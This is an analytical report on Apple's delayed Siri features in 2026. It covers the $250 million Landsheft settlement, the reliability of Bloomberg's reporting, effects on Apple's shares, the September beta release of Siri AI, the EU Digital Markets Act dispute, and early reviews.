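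The buyers' lawyers quoted findings from the National Advertising Division, the advertising watchdog, in their amended complaint, according to *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering*, an analysis by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. The watchdog had found that footnotes did not adequately qualify the "Available Now" banner on Apple's website, which stood above the new Siri abilities as well as features such as Genmoji, Apple's AI-made emoji. The watchdog's recommendations are voluntary and don't bind a court, but its finding bore directly on the buyers' complaint because Apple had advertised the Siri features under that banner.

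Apple agreed on May 5, 2026 to pay $250 million. These are the main terms and dates:

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Phones | All iPhone 16 models, including the 16e, and the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max |
| Purchases | In the US by US residents, June 10, 2024 to March 29, 2025, and not for resale |
| Number of phones | About 37 million |
| Payment per phone | $25 as a baseline, up to $95 if few people claim |
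| Lawyers' fees | Up to $70 million, taken from the fund |
| Deadline for claims | December 21, 2026 |
| Preliminary approval | July 17, 2026 |
| Final approval hearing | February 24, 2027 |

The court has not yet given the settlement final approval, and nobody will be paid unless it does. PhoneArena's *You might receive your share of Apple's $250M settlement earlier than expected* reported that the court first scheduled the hearing for September 29, 2027 and later moved it to an earlier date. Apple denies wrongdoing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) states that preliminary approval is not a finding of liability.

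How much each buyer gets depends on how many claim. Lake (2026), in *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*, cited a calculation by the newsletter TidBITS that payments would fall to $25 with about 7 million claims and reach $95 with about 1.8 million. In November the buyers' lawyers told the court that claimants would probably receive at least $61.06 per phone. Using TidBITS's calculation, that would mean no more than about 2.9 million claims, or one eligible phone in thirteen. Tsai (2026), in *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*, thought $25 was little consolation for someone who had spent more than $800 on a phone for features that never shipped, though he wasn't sure what would be better.

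The settlement is weak evidence about the 2026 date. It shows that Apple preferred paying to defending its 2024 advertising in court, but the amount is trivial for a company of Apple's size, less than two cents a share, and companies settle cases they might have won. In the agreement, Apple "anticipates delivering additional Siri Apple Intelligence features in future software updates" but gives no year, although Cook had told investors "this year" only days before. Lawyers avoid unnecessary commitments, so the omission doesn't mean that Apple privately expected to miss the 2026 date.

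The lawsuit also gave Apple a reason to hurry. According to Loeb & Loeb, Apple argued that buyers' damages disappear once it delivers the advertised features, and cited an earlier case in which a software update ended a claim against Hewlett-Packard. In February, with no settlement signed, releasing the features soon would have strengthened that defense, which no court tested.

### How far to trust Gurman

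Siegler and Macworld both accepted Gurman's account of the problems as accurate, and his record gave them good reason to. His leaks had also gone on for years and covered details as small as the week of a test release. It is hard to see how he could have done that without sources with real access.

Gurman's reporting deserved more trust on Siri's faults than on its release date. An employee testing the software can see that Siri cuts people off, but can only report the release date Apple currently plans, and Apple had changed its plans repeatedly. Gurman himself said the timing could change.

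His story made a March release look less likely but was fairly encouraging about 2026, so anyone who expected 2027 had to rely on Apple's earlier delays or guess that things were worse than his sources knew.

### What a better Siri was worth to Apple

According to Molla, Wedbush analyst Dan Ives thought making money from AI could add $75 to $100 to Apple's share price in the "coming few years". With about 14.68 billion shares, that is $1.1 trillion to $1.5 trillion, or 29% to 38% of Apple's value at the close on February 12. But Molla noted that Apple had just reported its best quarter ever without a fully working AI product. Even Siegler, who thought AI was the reason Apple had lost its place as the world's most valuable company, credited the recent recovery in its shares mostly to iPhone sales.

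These views conflict less than they seem to. The record quarter shows that Apple could sell plenty of iPhones without a better Siri, but not how many more it would have sold with one. Ives was talking about future income from AI in general, and Siri is only part of that.

Some evidence suggests that buyers cared. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the intense interest in the Siri features had surprised Apple and that the delay angered buyers. The Morgan Stanley survey mentioned earlier suggested that the delay had kept some iPhone owners from upgrading.

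In the Landsheft case, a survey commissioned by the buyers' lawyers put the premium people had paid because of the Siri marketing at 5.5%. On an average price of about $1,110, that is the $61 per phone mentioned in the November filing. Across 37 million phones it comes to $2.26 billion, about nine times the settlement. Apple objected that people buy iPhones for many reasons besides Siri, which is much the same point Molla made about the record quarter. The lawyers also had an obvious interest in a high number.

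Even if the survey was right, $2.26 billion is about 0.2% of the low end of Ives's estimate. The comparison is rough, because the survey figure covers less than ten months of American sales, while Ives was valuing years of worldwide profits. But the gap is too wide for a slightly higher price per phone to justify his estimate. Apple would need AI to make people replace their phones more often or to bring in money from services.

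Ives's estimate doesn't make a short delay very expensive either. Suppose the full $75 to $100 was already in the share price, and that the Siri delay pushed all of it back by six months. If investors discount future gains by 10% a year, the loss per share is:

$75 × (1 − 1.10^−0.5) ≈ $3.50, or about $4.70 for the $100 estimate

That is 1.3% to 1.7% of Wednesday's closing price, which fits the earlier estimate that the Siri report lowered Apple's shares by 1 to 2 percentage points over two days. To justify Thursday's whole fall of $13.77, investors would have had to become 14 to 18 percentage points less confident that the gain would ever come.

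Munster and Siegler disagreed mainly about whether Apple could fix Siri. Munster still expected it to, so he saw the delay as a little lost time. Siegler had become unsure that Apple could do it at all. An investor who agreed with Siegler had a reason to sell even if Apple was certain to release something in 2026.

### Doubts about the date and about quality

A September release would have answered some of the doubters but not others.

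| Doubter | Main doubt | Date or quality | Would a release in September answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gruber | The software wasn't ready for March, and May was too close to WWDC | Date | Yes; his argument pointed that way |
| Macworld | Important features would slip again | Both | Only if the features were complete and reliable |
| Siegler | Apple might be unable to fix Siri | Mostly quality | Only if Siri worked well |
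| Reece | Apple releases software too slowly for AI | Neither; he doubted Apple's pace | No |

The defenders mostly answered the doubts about the date. "Nothing promised has been missed" and "September is still 2026" are good replies to Macworld, but neither answers Siegler's doubts about quality. The only defense on quality was the argument about Google's models, which the faults Gurman described had already weakened.

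The date also depended on how good Apple needed Siri to be before releasing it. Its executives had said in 2025 that they cared more about reliability than about meeting a deadline, according to Gairola. If they still felt that way, bugs that Apple couldn't fix by September would delay the release and put the 2026 date in doubt. But Apple had told investors several times to expect the release in 2026 and was facing lawsuits over the last delay, so it had strong reasons not to miss that date. Macworld suggested that Apple might release an unfinished Siri with a beta label, which would let it meet the date before deciding whether Siri was good enough.

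## What Apple released in 2026, and who was right

Apple released all three promised Siri features on September 14, 2026, about six months after its internal target but within the year it had named publicly. It called the new assistant Siri AI and labelled it a beta. Few of the February claims ruled out a September release, so most were at least partly right.

### A spring without the new Siri

Neither iOS 26.4 nor iOS 26.5 contained the promised features. In the Landsheft settlement of May 5, after iOS 26.4 was due, Apple said it still anticipated delivering them. Apple's May announcements included new accessibility features and encrypted RCS messaging between iPhones and Android phones, but no Siri news.

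The Siri delay also held up a new product. On March 9, Bloomberg Law's *Apple Postpones Smart Home Display Launch as It Waits for New AI* (2026) reported that Apple had delayed a home display, code-named J490, until later in the year. Apple had first planned it for spring 2025, and then for March 2026, when it hoped Siri would be ready. This report also relied on unnamed people, so it does not independently confirm Gurman's story. But if Apple had scheduled hardware around the March target, it was serious about meeting it. Apple began selling a home display called HomeView, apparently the same product, on November 13.

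### Siri AI and its limits

Apple announced Siri AI at WWDC on June 8. It included all three abilities from 2024 under slightly different names, and Fortune (2026) described the announcement as fulfilling what Apple had first promised in 2024. Siri AI could also answer general questions from the web, draft text and keep earlier conversations in a separate app.

Developers could test it the same day. In *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026), MacRumors expected public betas in July and the finished software in the fall. The public betas came on time, according to MacTrast's *Apple Announces Date for Public Release of Upcoming Software Updates* (2026), but it was still unclear whether Siri AI would arrive with the first version of iOS 27 or later in the year. At its September iPhone event, Apple gave September 14 as the release date for both iOS 27 and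 Siri AI.

The release had several limits:

| Limit on September 14 | Details | Change since |
|---|---|---|
| Beta label | Apple did not present Siri AI as finished | Reviewers still found it unfinished in November |
| Language | English only | Five more languages on October 26 |
| Devices | iPhone 15 Pro or later, and recent iPads, Macs and watches | None reported |
| European Union | Not on iPhones, iPads or watches | Still unavailable in late October |
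| China | Not available while Apple dealt with regulators | None reported |
| Heavy use | Limits on some features that need powerful servers | None reported |

Apple said that most paid iCloud+ plans would raise the usage limits, according to 9to5Mac.

The supported iPhones included the iPhone 15 Pro, the 15 Pro Max and every iPhone 16, the same models as in the Landsheft settlement. Buyers in that case who still had their phones could therefore use the features, two years after Apple began selling the iPhone 16. Apple reserved its most powerful on-device model, which provides more expressive voices and more accurate dictation, for newer phones such as the iPhone Air and iPhone 17 Pro.

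Gizmodo's *Here’s When You Can Finally Download iOS 27 and Siri AI* had listed French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish for October, and Apple added all five as planned with iOS 27.2. In the announcement quoted in Tsai's *Siri AI Adds Languages* (2026), Apple promised traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese by the end of the year. It did not mention German, Italian, Dutch, Danish or Swedish, which its other AI features already support. Most speakers of those languages live in the European Union, where they couldn't use Siri AI on an iPhone anyway.

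### Why iPhone users in the European Union don't have it

Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU law meant to stop large technology companies from shutting out rivals. It requires Apple to let competing products work with its devices much as Apple's own products do. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple argued that releasing Siri AI would require it to give any rival assistant direct access to users' private data and control over their apps. It warned that attackers could hijack such assistants to steal passwords or alter files.

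Apple had proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants could safely use the same abilities as Siri AI. It wanted to release Siri AI first and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months. According to Apple, the European Commission rejected this and every other proposal.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that "absolutely nothing" in the law prevented Apple from introducing new products (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). He said Apple had failed to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards and had asked for an exemption instead. "That's not an option," he added, according to MacRumors' *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe Is Apple's* (2026).

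These accounts are more compatible than they sound. During Apple's 18 months, Siri AI would have had abilities that rival assistants were still waiting for, and the Commission could reasonably call that a temporary exemption. Regnier was right that the law did not ban Siri AI. Apple was objecting to the access it would have to give competitors if it released Siri AI. The real disagreement is about whether Apple could have provided that access safely from the first day, which is hard for an outsider to judge.

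Tim Cook later spoke with Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, and an EU spokesperson called it "a constructive exchange", according to Euronext. Europe accounted for nearly 27% of Apple's sales in its last fiscal year, though that figure includes countries outside the EU. On October 26 Apple said it was still trying to find "a path forward". EU users could run Siri AI on Macs and the Vision Pro headset.

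### How well the three features work

Apple shipped Siri's ability to use personal data, and users seem happiest with this feature. In *Siri Successes and Failures*, the podcaster podfeet (2026) describes asking Siri whether she had ever donated to an app called Blip. Within a second or two, Siri found a thank-you email from July 2025 and a completed reminder. It also found the pickup time for a HomeView order. When she phoned a hotel about a reservation, her confirmation number appeared on the screen while the phone was still ringing.

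Siri does make the kind of mistake Gruber worried about in 2025, when he pointed out that it might find the wrong flight. During the summer beta, Techlicious asked for the latest transaction in Messages and got an earlier payment from the same day. Siri found the right one only after being told its first answer was wrong. Someone who already knows the answer can correct Siri, but someone asking about a flight on the way to the airport may not notice the mistake.

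Apple also shipped the feature that lets Siri **understand what is on the screen**. In September, Apple gave the example of a user who is looking at a sports team's website and asks Siri to add all the upcoming home games to a calendar. *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the TechCrunch reviewer Ivan Mehta, who for years had barely used Siri except for timers and alarms. With iOS 27, he began using it repeatedly for complex requests and to make sense of what was on the screen. There are fewer detailed tests of this feature than of the other two.

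Of the promised Siri features, the ability to take actions inside apps was the least complete. In 2024 Apple had promised hundreds of actions across its own and other companies' apps. Siri AI could edit and share a set of photos, a task much like the command that Gurman had reported was behind schedule. It could also send a WhatsApp message or play an Audible book. But in its September announcement, Apple said only that users would "soon" be able to draft an email in Microsoft Outlook or search for homework in Notability.

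Other developers must do part of the remaining work. Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Siri AI* reports that Siri couldn't order coffee and a donut through the delivery app DoorDash during the beta, largely because developers had not yet built the necessary connections. Google's Gemini managed the same order on a Samsung phone, though it took more than two minutes.

Actions that Siri supports can also be slow or fail unpredictably. Podfeet could usually use Siri to send Telegram messages, but sometimes it replied that it couldn't. Her garage door took five to ten seconds to open after Siri recognized the command. In *Siri is broken*, the programmer davep (2026) describes worse problems with timers and reminders on an Apple Watch. Requests that used to be almost instant took about 20 seconds when they worked, and more often they failed.

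The new design may explain some of this. Andrew Cunningham of Ars Technica, also quoted by Tsai, found that most Siri requests on a Mac failed without an internet connection, because Siri AI mainly uses a model on Apple's servers. Davep's earlier watch requests were fast because the device processed the speech itself. If simple requests now go to a server, Siri could well be slower at setting a timer even though it is more capable overall.

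Reviews were favorable overall. The technology writer David Pogue tried 125 requests on the finished release and called the new Siri "a life changer". His test was informal, and Apple's staff had not used the same requests, so it can't show how much Siri improved on the failure rate Gurman reported in 2025.

Federico Viticci (2026) was more critical in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, his long review for MacStories, a site that covers Apple. He considered Apple's models "subpar" and would not use Siri AI instead of ChatGPT for anything beyond simple questions. He also missed an "agent mode" for longer tasks. But he was won over by Siri's ability to act inside iPhone apps in ways no outside assistant could. In November, Persaud (2026), in *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, still found inconsistent bugs, although the new Siri was better than the old one. Apple has fixed at least some faults.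 Podfeet reported that after the October update, opening an old Siri conversation no longer launched unrelated apps.

### Apple's explanation of the delay

Mike Rockwell, who took over Siri in 2025, explained the delay to journalists after the June announcement. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*, he said Apple had built a first version on top of the original Siri and "had it working", but didn't think that version delivered the experience it wanted. Apple already had a second design that required much larger changes, so it chose that one and rebuilt Siri "from the ground up".

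Rockwell's account matches the sequence Craig Federighi had described a year earlier, but it is more flattering. Federighi had said the first version wasn't reliable enough, while Rockwell made the decision sound more like a choice of the better product. Both can be true, but calling the first version "working" is generous, since it failed about a third of the time, according to Gurman's sources.

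TechRadar's *‘We tore it to the ground’* (2026) noted another weakness, that a company with Apple's talent might have been expected to know from the start what a real AI assistant would require. The article still described the decision to rebuild as probably correct.

Rockwell's explanation also doesn't cover the delay past March 2026, which matters most here. The rebuild can explain why Siri missed 2025, but it was already under way when Apple set the March 2026 target. Apple never acknowledged that target, so it has had no reason to explain publicly why Siri missed it. The slowness and inaccuracy Gurman described remain the best available explanation.

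Federighi also said that Siri AI uses none of the models Google offers its customers and none of the infrastructure Google uses to provide them (Miller, 2026, *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*). Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reported that Apple used Gemini models in training its own. That fits the March report that Apple could use Gemini to train smaller models.

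### The February claims against the record

| Claim in February | Who made it | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new Siri would launch in 2026 | Apple, to CNBC | Apple released it as a beta on September 14 | Right, if a beta counts |
| Siri was slow and inaccurate in testing | Gurman | Apple released none of it in the spring | Probably right |
| Some features might miss iOS 26.4 | Gurman | All three missed it | Right, and too cautious |
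| Apple was spreading the features over several versions | Gurman | They arrived together | Wrong about the outcome |
| Some features might wait until iOS 27 | Gurman | All three did | Right |
| Personal data was especially likely to slip | Gurman | All three slipped equally | Impossible to judge |
| Web search might still come in March | Gurman | Apple introduced web answers with Siri AI | Apparently wrong |
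| Apple might offer unreliable features as a "preview" | Gurman | The whole assistant had a beta label | Close |
| A more chatbot-like Siri with its own app was planned for iOS 27 | Gurman | Siri AI fits the description | Right |
| iOS 26.4 and 26.5 were both unlikely | Gruber | Neither had the features | Right |
| Features might slip again, or come as an opt-in beta | Macworld | They slipped, and came as a beta users could opt out of | Mostly right |
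| Apple might be unable to fix Siri | Siegler | Most reviewers found it much better | Mostly wrong so far |
| Apple was too slow to compete in AI | Reece | Siri AI still trailed its rivals | Supported |
| The iOS 27 version might be late too | Mayo | It came with iOS 27 | Wrong |
| Apple had missed no public date | MacRumors | It met the 2026 date | Right |
| Apple would not keep promoting a seriously delayed Siri | AppleInsider | Siri came six months after the internal target | Wrong |
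| Google's models had removed the main obstacle | Some defenders | Siri improved, but still missed March | Partly right |
| The delay would last 3 to 7 months | Munster | It lasted about six | Right |

The September beta should count as a launch. Outside the EU and China, anyone with a supported phone set to English could get it through an ordinary software update without joining a test program, and Apple advertised Siri AI as the main feature of iOS 27. Still, because Apple labeled it a beta, it is fair to say that the company kept its promise about the date more fully than its promise about the product. Steve Kovach's stronger claim, that Apple would deliver "as promised", is harder to judge because the app actions were incomplete.

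Gurman's main mistake was to expect a gradual release. His report may still have been accurate when he published it, since he was describing what Apple was working on and warned that the plan could change. Apple may have decided it was simpler to combine the late features with the larger redesign. A small piece of evidence for this is a MacRumors report, quoted by Tsai, that software for Apple's HomePod speaker referred to the system behind Siri AI as "Linwood". Gurman had used that name for the project whose features were running late, and "Campo" for the iOS 27 redesign.

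In February, Benjamin Mayo worried that the iOS 27 version of Siri would also be late. He changed his mind well before the release, and in *The New Siri AI*, written during the beta, he called Siri "reliably intelligent. Finally."

Reece's criticism has held up better. Viticci compared the Siri app to chatbots from two years earlier, and Cunningham thought the new Siri showed both how far behind Apple had been and how much it had caught up. Neither view contradicts Apple's statement to CNBC, which covered only the date.

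### Apple's shares after February

Apple's shares recovered to a record by early June. E*TRADE placed the record about three weeks before June 25, which suggests a date around June 4. If so, the shares had fully recovered before Apple formally announced Siri AI on June 8, let alone released it. They fell 1.9% after the announcement, according to DesignRush's *Apple Debuts Siri AI at WWDC26 But Investors Aren't Sold* (2026).

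Apple's shares fell 6.1% on June 25, the day it raised Mac and iPad prices, and closed at their lowest level in more than seven weeks.

In late July Apple forecast that iPhone sales would grow by a percentage in the mid-teens, down from 22% the quarter before, and that its profit margins would come under pressure. KeyBanc downgraded the shares that month over iPhone demand. Herrera (2026) reported in *Apple may scrap its all-glass iPhone* that the investment firm Jefferies cut its rating to the equivalent of "sell" on August 10. Jefferies cited memory prices, signs that Apple had canceled an all-glass iPhone, and limited progress in AI. At least six firms then had such ratings on Apple, matching a high from 2012.

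Even the pessimists valued Apple above its February price. Jefferies lowered its target from $285.56 to $263.66, still about $2 above the close on February 12.

The June record doesn't rule out the Siri report as a cause of the February fall, even though the shares recovered while Siri was still missing. Memory prices also kept rising through the spring while Apple's shares climbed, and then helped to cause a 6.1% fall three weeks after the record. Investors can worry about a problem in February, care more about good news in May, and worry about the same problem again in June.

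A share price also combines the effects of all the news about a company. Suppose the Siri report permanently lowered Apple's value by 1%, and other news over the next four months raised it by 12%. The shares would end up about 11% higher, and nobody could detect the 1% loss from the June price. Conversely, if Apple's shares had jumped on September 14, that would have shown that investors liked the new Siri, but not that its delay had cost Apple $202 billion in February.

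Shares also often recover somewhat after a large fall, whatever the cause. E*TRADE looked at 34 earlier occasions when Apple fell 5% to 10% in a day and closed at its lowest level in at least 30 trading days. Five trading days later, the shares were higher 59% of the time, with an average gain of 1.1%, but after ten days the average gain was only 0.1%. Apple's partial rebound on February 17 was therefore not unusual, and by June there had been too much other news to attribute the recovery to one story about Siri.
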